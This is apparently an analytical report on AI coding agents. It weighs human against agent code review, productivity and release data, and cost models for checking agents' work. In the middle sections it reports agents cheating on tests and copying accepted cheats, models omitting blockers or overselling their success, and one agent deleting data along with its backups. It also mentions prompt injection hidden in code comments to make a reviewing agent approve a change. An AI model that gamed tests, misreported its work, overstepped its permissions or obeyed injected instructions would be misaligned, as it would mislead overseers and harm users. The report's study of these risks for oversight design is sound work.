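Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, thinks companies should stop requiring people to review routine code changes. An independent agent would review them instead, and a person would step in when the agent was uncertain or the change was risky. Monperrus bases this argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

Monperrus starts by claiming that agents can do everything code review is for: find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. The claim is convincing for style, which automatic tools have handled for years. For defects, Monperrus relies partly on agents' success rate of more than 80% on SWE-bench. But METR's maintainers rejected about half of the changes by earlier agents that had passed a version of that benchmark, so a high score is weak evidence that review is unnecessary.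 More relevant are the studies Monperrus cites in which automated review comments were about as good as those of trained reviewers.

Knowledge of the code is harder to delegate. An agent can explain any change, but a developer has to ask and take in the answer. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when the participants had to extend the code without the agent. The OpenAI team that stopped requiring human review held a daily 45-minute meeting partly to keep up with its own code.

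Monperrus then argues that human review of agents' code gives only an appearance of safety, because a tired reviewer approves code that looks plausible and passes its tests. This probably describes many four-minute reviews. However, METR's maintainers found real faults in code that they knew had passed tests. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for high-quality reviews, so they had good reason to take their time. Their results suggest that careful review works, and a company could have people review fewer changes properly instead of giving up on review.

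Monperrus is right that human review doesn't scale, as the queue of 40 changes a night shows. But an agent's approval may still not be good enough for the changes nobody reads.

The last part of the argument is that as agents catch more errors, fewer remain that only a person would find, while a person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth, but gives no count of the errors that people would still catch. If a $33 review finds one additional error in every 100 changes, finding each error costs about $3,300, and the reviews save money if the average error would have cost more than that. A company could estimate its own rate by having engineers review a random sample of the changes its agents had approved.

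Agents' reviews take time and tokens, and a language model can give different answers to the same question, so Monperrus also overstates the case in calling these reviews instantaneous and deterministic. Monperrus does acknowledge that they are open to a new kind of attack, in which somebody hides instructions in a code comment to make the reviewing agent approve the change.

Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so the disagreement is largely about which changes count as routine. If an agent sorts the changes, a dangerous one it mislabels as routine could be merged without a person seeing it.

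### Whether agent reviewers miss the same errors

Monperrus concedes that a reviewing agent may overlook the same vulnerabilities that its model tends to write, but does not measure how often this happens. If four of the 40 nightly changes contain a serious error and a reviewing agent misses 20% of such errors, nearly six get through each week. Adding a second reviewer that also misses 20%, independently of the first, reduces that to about one a week. But if both reviewers miss the same errors, the second review costs money without catching any more of them.

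*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running the same model wrote and reviewed code. Each programming problem included one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent that produced the wrong answer to pass the test was therefore cheating.

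Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, but as a reviewer the same model approved only one of 172 cheats. A model can evidently detect faults in other agents' code that it sometimes introduces in its own.

This was a favourable test, because the cheating broke an explicit rule and left visible traces in the code. A misunderstood request may leave no such traces. If a customer asks for invoices without "invalid characters", both the author and the reviewer of the code may think it correct to turn O'Brien into OBrien. The reviewing agents on the healthcare platform came from the same model family as the builder, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that these agents may have shared its blind spots. For hard decisions, the owner also consulted models from Google and OpenAI. Different models may make different mistakes, but the same vague request can still mislead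 all of them.

Bhati recommends combining different kinds of evidence, such as static analysis, tests written by people and a limited release to a few users. A limited release could expose the O'Brien mistake even if every model had approved the code, as long as one of those users had an apostrophe in their name.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Catching a cheat doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. In the same reviewer experiment, Vaid showed each cheat to another agent, nearly always labeled as rejected by the reviewer. Of those 172 agents, 59 (34%) then cheated.

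Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. In some, agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it hadn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when there was nothing yet to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only four of 68 agents working in teams cheated without it.

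Both the label and the working example seem to matter. An agent learns from the label what the system allows, and from the example how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. When Vaid added a line to the file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

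An accepted cheat could also affect an always-running agent's later runs. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so little of the effect carried over. Vaid did not test what happens when the cheat itself stays in a repository for months. Removing rejected code from the shared record might help, but that is also untested.

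These rates would greatly overstate cheating in ordinary work, since most of the tasks had a test that code could pass only by cheating. Most of the agents also ran on one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or task, since Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

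### What agents leave out of their reports

A report like the ones Claude Opus 5.5 wrote saves a reviewer a lot of work because it points directly to the problem. Other models disclose less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". On most of the company's other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

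The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but if he is right, an AI reviewer would be a particularly weak check on this model.

Agents also give misleading reports in everyday use. Baumann and colleagues report that the research organisation Transluce analysed the SWE-chat sessions and found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of them. If the same rate applied to 40 changes a night, about five a week would come with an exaggerated account of the agent's work. The number could be higher for unattended work, where no user is present to object.

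Suppose the agent repairing the invoice export can't find the file of sample invoices its tests need. It makes up its own samples, all with simple names, and reports only that every test passed. This is true, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will approve the change without knowing that nobody tested it on realistic data. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce such omissions. A company that runs the models in its own harness would have to write similar instructions and test them, for example by removing a file and checking whether the agent reports that it's missing.

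## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Code that has passed review does nothing for users until someone releases it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of this last step, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Developers who adopted the tools made up to 180% more commits but only about 30% more releases. This gap is hard to interpret for always-running agents because the study doesn't estimate releases separately for autonomous agents, the most similar of the three generations.

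### Matching developers a year apart

The first generation is autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as GitHub's Copilot agent and the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, take a task and return a pull request. They run unattended, but a person usually assigns each task.

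People often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools. That developer had opened a pull request on the same date (or in the same week) one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks. Going back a year also avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately.

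The researchers then compared each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with that developer's earlier average. The autonomous agents' own output had no comparison group and was zero before adoption by definition, so the researchers measured it as a share of the developer's earlier output. The last column shows the same measurements for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software with everything it needs to run.

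| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% | 12% |

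The totals are sums of separate estimates, since nobody followed one group through all three generations. Autonomous agents account for 34 percentage points of the 179% increase in commits and 14 points of the 53% increase in projects. Apart from lines of code, their largest effect was on pull requests, which they use to deliver their work. "Projects" means the number of repositories a developer contributed to in a week, so a 53% increase doesn't mean 53% more new products.

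Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the researchers didn't calculate a release figure for autonomous agents because these agents can't release software directly. A person can release what an agent wrote, though, and any such releases would count towards the column for interactive agents. Developers who took up GitHub's autonomous agent released 38% more often, while those who took up Codex showed no change. This may be because the two groups were different kinds of developers.

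The evidence therefore doesn't show that autonomous agents add commits without adding releases. For the first two generations alone, commits increased by 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

### How solid the release figure is

The percentages give every developer equal weight, however little each produces. If one person goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters most for autonomous agents. The agents' commits added 105% for the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.3 commits a week, but 7% for the most active quarter, who had averaged about 20. Similarly, the tenth of developers who had released most often before adopting an agent did not make more releases afterwards.

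Demirer and colleagues checked for bias by applying the same method to two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were briefly much more active, but after 21 to 30 weeks their commits were up by only 14%, which could be chance. Docker adopters had a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if that whole increase came from adopters having a busy period, and the estimate for interactive agents had the same bias, the agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

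The same subtraction leaves much less of the increase in releases. Autocomplete's 10% increase is smaller than Docker's 12%, and the 20% increase for interactive agents would shrink to about 8%, which is small enough to be due to chance. The subtraction probably removes too much, because Docker may itself help people release software. But the study gives much stronger evidence that AI tools increase commits than that they increase releases.

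Other features of the measure could make it too low. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers could include only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. This left about 14,000 of the roughly 121,000 agent adoptions they studied and excluded anyone who used an agent to finish a first product. Counting releases also ignores their size. A team that releases on the first of every month could put twice as many improvements into each version without changing the count.

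The data come from public projects. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that the method identified only 24% of the people using autonomous agents. The rest used them only in private projects. OpenAI's internal product would also be missing, although hundreds of employees used it. The data include no direct measure of quality, so a release that fixed a serious fault counted the same as one that introduced such a fault.

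The tools have also improved since the study, in which all developers had adopted them by December 2025. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and several stronger models have followed. The 180% figure is therefore probably too low for current tools, but it is unknown whether releases have kept pace.

### More apps but no more use

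Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in four marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New Google Play apps declined for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

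People do not seem to have wanted the additional apps. As a measure of total use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple, Google Play and Chrome were flat or falling even as the number of apps grew. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

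This could mean that the additional apps are poor or that people have trouble finding them among so many, and the researchers can't tell which. They do rule out that many small apps each found a modest audience, because total use would then have risen. A program someone builds for their own household could be worth the effort with a single user, but a company that pays for agents to win customers should not expect more apps to bring more customers.

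### A model of the bottleneck

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, from lines of code to releases. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with their own effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release. The benefit of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is close to zero.

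An example shows how restrictive this is. It uses the elasticity of 0.25 but gives machine output and human effort equal weight, so it is an illustration and not the researchers' estimate for software:

*Y* = (0.5·*A*^(−3) + 0.5·*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the amount of machine output, *H* is human effort and *Y* is the finished product. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When *A* and *H* are both 1, so is *Y*. Raising *A* to 2.8, the size of the total increase in commits, raises *Y* to only about 1.24, and even unlimited machine output would raise it to only 1.26. If *A* is 2.8 and human effort, such as reviewing, also rises by 10%, *Y* reaches 1.36, which is more than it would reach with any amount of extra code alone.

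The researchers' own version gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 and applies the formula five times between lines of code and releases. With those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI helped only with writing it. Interactive agents exceeded that limit, with a 20% increase in releases. The researchers explain that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. In the model, an improvement at a late stage raises final output more than an equal improvement at an early one, because fewer human steps follow it. A tool that speeds up release testing might therefore help a company more than another agent that writes code.

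The estimate of 0.25 is less well supported than the reasoning behind it. The researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code. But Docker writes no code, and its effects shrink similarly, from 183% for lines of code to 12% for releases. At three of the six stages, Docker's effect is larger than autocomplete's. Some of the shrinking may therefore come from how the stages are measured, since a few very large changes can inflate the line count.

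The model also assumes that machine output has no value until a person reviews it. That is already untrue for teams that merge agents' code without reading it, though they may release more errors as a result.

### Lasting bottlenecks or slow adjustment

The gap between commits and releases could persist because people have to decide which features customers want, test a product on them and take responsibility for a release. If agents can't do this work, better coding models will mostly lengthen the queue of changes awaiting review. The model applies to this case because it holds human effort at the later stages constant.

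Alternatively, companies may not have reorganised yet. Developers who spend less time writing code could spend more of it reviewing and releasing, but that requires new roles and habits. Demirer told Eastwood that the results reflect ways of working designed before AI. He recommends smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also suggests finding where employees lose the most time and using AI there.

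Commits jumped as soon as developers adopted an agent, while releases rose gradually over the following months, which gives some support to slow adjustment. But releases would also rise gradually if new code takes months to reach a release, and 30 weeks is too short to tell these explanations apart. The OpenAI team that stopped requiring human review shows what reorganisation can achieve, but it kept a person in charge of releases, so it only moved the bottleneck.

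Following the same developers for another year or two would help explain the gap between commits and releases. If their releases caught up with their commits while their tools stayed the same, slow adjustment would be the better explanation. But the tools change every few months, so a rise in releases could instead come from agents taking over the later stages.

### Speed and complexity after projects adopt agents

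The best-known evidence that AI slows programmers down is out of date. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Its second trial, which began that August, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that returning participants were about 18% faster with AI and new participants about 4% faster, though either result could be due to chance.

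Those figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

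Tools that speed up individual developers don't necessarily speed up the whole project. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared GitHub projects that had started accepting agents' pull requests with similar projects that hadn't. In 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In 167 projects that already used AI code editors, commits rose by only 4% and added lines by 1%, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

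This suggests a lower value for autonomous agents than the 34 points in Demirer's table, which count every commit an agent made, including any that replaced work the developer would otherwise have done with an interactive agent. But a developer can spread extra work over several projects, so a study of single projects would miss some of it. The projects with earlier AI tools were also larger and more popular, so they may have had stricter reviews.

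In both groups, warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18%, and complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 35%. The rise in warnings in the smaller group could be chance. In the projects with earlier AI tools, complexity was already high two months before they started using agents, so agents can't have caused all of it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 807 projects that adopted Cursor found the same pattern. The projects sped up for a while, but the complexity remained and eventually slowed them down.

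Complexity matters because maintenance makes up most of the cost of software, about 70% by one classic estimate. If agents halved the other 30%, they would save 15% of the total, and a 21% rise in maintenance costs would cancel that saving. A 35% rise in complexity doesn't translate directly into higher maintenance costs, and agents can do some of the maintenance too. But a company that counts only the time saved on writing code will overestimate its gain.

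Written instructions for agents may limit the loss of quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) grouped projects by how developed their practices for working with AI were, including the instructions they kept in the repository. Quality fell most in the group with the least developed practices, which gained no extra speed. Teams that write such instructions may be more careful in general, which could explain part of the difference. Even in the 40 projects with the most advanced practices, which probably used agents most heavily, the share of duplicated code rose by 31%.

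### Whether people rewrite agents' code sooner

Code that developers replace soon after merging may have been poor. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from the summer of 2025 and checked a sample of the merged changes after three days, one week and three weeks. Changes written by people survived completely intact more often than those of any of the five agents, but the differences were small.

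*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found a more favourable result in 37,623 pull requests by agents or people from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, about half the rate for people's. Agents' code was also less likely to contain certain security weaknesses, such as passwords written into the program. According to the summary in *Will It Survive?* (2026), no agent's changes needed more follow-up work than people's over 90 days, although developers reverted Devin's more often.

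Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure code survival. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines from 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervised, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code regardless of the method. Whether code from Devin, which works autonomously, outlasted human code depended on the method.

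In 15 of 22 analyses, developers appeared to change Devin's code sooner than code written by people. Those analyses treated every line as a separate piece of evidence, but a single commit can rewrite a thousand lines. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines from the same project changing together, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels for who wrote what. They also repeated five published studies on their own data and found that changing one choice altered each result.

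These studies therefore give no good reason to think that developers discard autonomous agents' code faster than human-written code. However, survival is a weak sign of quality, because people also leave unused code alone. About 75% of the Codex pull requests that Popescu and colleagues collected were in GitHub projects with no stars, compared with about 41% of the human-written ones.

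## When a person still needs to check

Having a person check an agent's work is worthwhile when the errors the check prevents would cost more, on average, than the check itself. An owner can work this out from a few numbers, without needing the price of running the agent.

### The value of one check

Suppose an agent finishes a piece of work, such as a bug fix, that is either right or wrong. Six numbers describe the owner's choice:

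- *p* is the chance that the output is right.
- *v* is what a right output is worth.
- *c* is the cost of the run.
- *L* is the loss from an escaped error.
- *k* is the cost of a check.
- *d* is the share of errors that a check catches.

If nobody checks, the owner gains *v* when the output is right, loses *L* when it is wrong, and pays *c* either way. On average, unattended work is worth:

*pv* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

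With a check, only the errors that the reviewer misses do any damage, but the owner also pays *k*. Checked work is worth:

*pv* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* − *k*

The second amount is larger than the first when:

*k* < (1 − *p*)*dL*

The right-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. *v* and *c* cancel out, so they don't affect whether someone should check the result, though they do help determine whether the job is worth giving to an agent.

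Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, a correct result is worth $200, and each run costs $10. An engineer who earns $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each result and catches 70% of the errors.

| Loss from an escaped error | Average value, unattended | Average value, checked |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $140 | $111 |
| $1,000 | $70 | $90 |
| $100,000 | −$9,830 | −$2,880 |

Checking saves money when an escaped error costs more than about $714. Above $4,000, the work loses money even with checking. At $100,000, the same $50 review would have to catch 98.8% of the errors for the work to break even. An agent this unreliable should not have access that makes such a loss possible. Narrow permissions and backups reduce *L*, which can make the check unnecessary.

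The formulas assume that a caught error costs nothing more and that the reviewer never rejects good work. Reviewers probably do reject some, as METR's maintainers did. If the engineer in the example wrongly rejected 10% of right results, the owner would lose another $18 per run, and the threshold would rise from $714 to about $970. But someone can often repair a caught error. If a $50 repair produced the $200 result, the threshold would fall to about $564.

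### When nobody knows the success rate

An owner rarely knows *p* and can't reliably estimate it from the agent's own report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but only 44% of it passed an independent test.

To decide whether to check, the owner can count the share of checks that find an error. This share equals (1 − *p*) times *d*, so the owner doesn't need to know *p* and *d* separately. Checking pays as long as the share is above *k*/*L*, which is 5% for a $50 check and a $1,000 loss.

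After 59 consecutive clean checks, the owner could be 95% confident that the share of results with errors is below 5%, and could stop checking every result. If an escaped error costs $100,000, the share must be below 0.05% before the owner can stop, and showing that would take about 6,000 clean checks, at a cost of $300,000. A good record can therefore justify leaving an agent unchecked when its mistakes are cheap, but rarely when they are very expensive.

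An owner with fewer results can combine them with outside evidence. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, suggest starting from a benchmark's success rate and updating it after each success or failure. If the owner treats the benchmark as nine successes and one failure, the first estimate is 90%. If the agent then succeeds 20 times in a row, the estimate rises to 29 out of 30, or 97%. A new model or a different kind of task makes the old count less reliable.

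A run of clean checks could also mean the reviewer isn't catching errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test for this. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has a *d* of about 70%, though with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 86%. Someone also has to remove the planted errors the reviewer missed.

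### Reviewers who stop looking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them well. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem, automation bias, in which people trust an AI system more than they should. It still recommends that people work alongside AI where a wrong decision could do serious harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing, but warns that this is often impractical, for example when decisions come too quickly.

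Much of the evidence that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' descriptions of their own experience. It doesn't show how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents' work. But even a modest decline can make a check not worth its cost. With a $1,000 loss, the $50 check in the example pays only if the reviewer catches more than half of the errors. If that share, *d*, fell from 70% to 40%, checked work would be worth $60, less than the $70 from unattended work. The owner might not notice, and might even give the agent more access because a person was reviewing its work.

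Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. This could mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that most requests are harmless. Deliberately including some requests that users should reject, and counting how many they approve, would help tell these explanations apart.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them, and grouping related actions into one review. They suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that no one approve output they stand to benefit from. The researchers have not tested these proposals together. Employers could also track how fast reviewers work and how often they disagree with the agent, but the researchers warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing carefully.

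### Repeated errors and other people's losses

The formula treats each run separately, but an always-running agent can make the same mistake every night because of one wrong note in its memory. If the mistake costs $100 a night and goes unnoticed for 30 nights, the loss is $3,000. A check on the first night could prevent nearly all of it. The formula therefore undervalues checks made just after someone changes the model, the instructions or the stored notes.

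The owner may also leave out losses that fall on other people. Suppose an escaped error costs $1,000 in total, but the owner pays only $300 of it. The owner does better without a check, netting $140 instead of $111. When everyone's losses are counted, checking is better, netting $90 instead of $70.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a two-week experiment that found ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents. It concludes that the harm can reach well beyond an agent's owner and that nobody has settled who is responsible for it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* discusses one case in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. If owners had to pay for all the damage their agents caused, more of them would find checks worthwhile.

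### How the cases compare

Four features explain much of the difference between the earlier cases: whether software can check the result, whether someone can undo a mistake, how much damage a mistake could do, and how soon someone would notice it.

| Case | Automatic verifier | Undoing a mistake | Possible loss | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's translation | Strong: the old version's tests | Usually easy | Faults in a widely used tool | Mostly before the merge | In a commercial product within five weeks |
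| Cursor's browser | Partial: the compiler and screenshots | Easy | Small, since it was research | Fast for crashes, slow for design | Displayed pages, with faults |
| OpenAI's internal product | Partial: tests and reviews by agents | Usually easy | Limited while colleagues were the main users | Soon after colleagues used it | Hundreds of users |
| Andon Market | Almost none for prices or stock | Partly possible | Much of a $100,000 budget | Weeks or months | Still losing money in September |
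| PocketOS | None that stopped the deletion | Hard, since the backups went too | Customers' business records | Too late to help | A 30-hour outage |

A verifier makes the work that passes it more likely to be right. Being able to undo a mistake reduces the loss, and quick feedback limits how often the mistake repeats. Quick feedback helps little after an irreversible action, as at PocketOS.

An owner should therefore first ask how much harm the worst mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. If that risk is acceptable, as it was for Cursor's browser, even a weak verifier may be enough. If it isn't, a good test suite for the agent's code won't help, because the tests don't cover what the agent does with its other permissions. The cases also differed in their models, their budgets and how closely people watched, so comparing them can help an owner decide what to ask but can't show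 how much each feature matters.

### Setting the goal and approving risky steps

Jha and colleagues divide agents' autonomy into six levels by what a person still has to approve. At the second-highest level, a person approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request. At the highest level, the agent starts maintenance work by itself, and people approve only its policies and the exceptions. The same product can be at different levels depending on how someone uses it.

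People's time is usually most valuable before the run, because one good decision about the goal improves every run that follows. Sumner's decision to translate Bun was an example. Suppose an engineer spends an hour, at $100, clarifying instructions that an agent will use 50 times, which costs $2 per run. If the clearer instructions raise the success rate from 90% to 92%, and each escaped error causes a $1,000 loss, each unattended run is worth $24 more.

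During the run, a person can approve a few risky steps instead of all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends choosing those steps by their risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. If an agent takes 500 actions a night, approving them at 10 seconds each would take 83 minutes. If only 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a person could spend two minutes on each of those four actions and finish in eight. The approvals can often wait until morning, though this causes some delay.

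Some steps also deserve a person's attention because they commit the agent to one of several reasonable approaches. Wang and colleagues argue that agents should let the user choose at such points, and that a single autonomy setting for the whole task can't provide that choice.

An approval requirement works only if the agent can't continue without the approval. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the action goes ahead anyway. Lemkin's freeze at Replit failed in a similar way. Jarmak would expand an agent's authority one type of action at a time, since a good record of editing code is no evidence that the agent can safely delete files.

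Software can handle some approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call for destructive actions before the call runs. Willison prefers this to constant requests for approval but notes that it would still have missed 11% of cases. If that rate held in practice, an agent that attempted one destructive action every 100 nights would get one past the classifier about every 900 nights. Such a check costs very little, so it is worth having even when the possible loss is small, but a large possible loss still calls for stricter limits.

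### Checks in the middle of a task

If an early mistake spoils the rest of a task, a check halfway through can save more work than a check at the end. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually had to go through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo the rest.

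The researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimise total time, weighing the time each check takes against the chance of an error and the time needed to find and fix it later. In one five-step example, the agent had a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance for each of the others. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second and third steps, then lets the agent continue to the end.

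In a test with 48 people, the scheduled checks reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. However, the agents were simulated, with fixed speeds and success rates, and the participants were available to answer each check. A check scheduled for 2 a.m. could hold up the work for seven hours if no one answered until morning, so an owner would want fewer overnight checks than the model's schedule includes.

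### Sampling results and handling exceptions

When mistakes are cheap but tend to repeat, the owner can check a random sample of runs. Suppose a lasting mistake appears about once in 100 nightly runs and costs $100 a night until someone finds it, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the runs they check. Checking every run costs $50 a night, and mistakes add a little over $1 a night in losses. Checking one run in six costs about $8 a night, but a mistake then lasts about nine nights, which adds about $9 a night in losses. The total is about $17 a night, a third of the cost of checking everything.

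Reviewing a sample of runs is a bad way to prevent a single disaster. A reviewer who reads one run in six will probably miss the one that deletes the customer database, and even if they read it, the deletion will usually have already happened.

Management by exception, where people see only the cases referred to them, takes the least time, but something has to recognise those cases. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is somewhat encouraging, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent that doesn't realise it has misunderstood a request won't refer the case to anyone, so an owner who handles only exceptions should still check a sample of the other cases.

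Exceptions also tend to be the hardest cases, and the people handling them may have had little recent practice. They should therefore do some ordinary work too, which makes this arrangement more expensive than it looks.

### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

The right amount of checking varies between people and tasks, so a fixed setting will often be wrong. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, 12 about losing their understanding of the code, and 10 about security holes. Even so, they didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

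Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks the developer for approval. The developer can set hard limits, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", which software enforces regardless of what the model decides. For other actions, a small statistical model estimates whether the developer would approve, using 13 pieces of information that include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and whether the developer has refused similar changes before. In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Actions that score between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig lists them for the developer to inspect afterwards. Hedwig stops and asks if the score is below 0.20. The developer can also withdraw trust for one type of change without resetting everything else.

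Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 file changes in total. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which changes each would want to review. It chose four for the cautious developer. Hedwig asked that developer six questions, which covered all four changes. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked two questions and missed two changes it was instructed to raise. The permissive developer wanted no questions, but Hedwig asked four, while Claude Code asked none.

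Shukla and colleagues argue that a needless question takes two seconds of a developer's time, while an unreviewed change could do much more harm. That is true when the developer is at the keyboard, but an agent working overnight might wait until morning for an answer. The test was also very small, with one run for each condition, and Hedwig learned from invented decisions instead of a real person's. One of its learned weights appears to have moved the wrong way. After training on the cautious developer's refusals of risky types of change, the system counted that risk more heavily in favor of automatic approval.

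Learning from approvals is also risky because a tired developer who approves everything would teach Hedwig to stop asking for approval just when they were least likely to notice a mistake. Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether a change can be undone, which would matter a great deal for unattended work.

### The case against full autonomy

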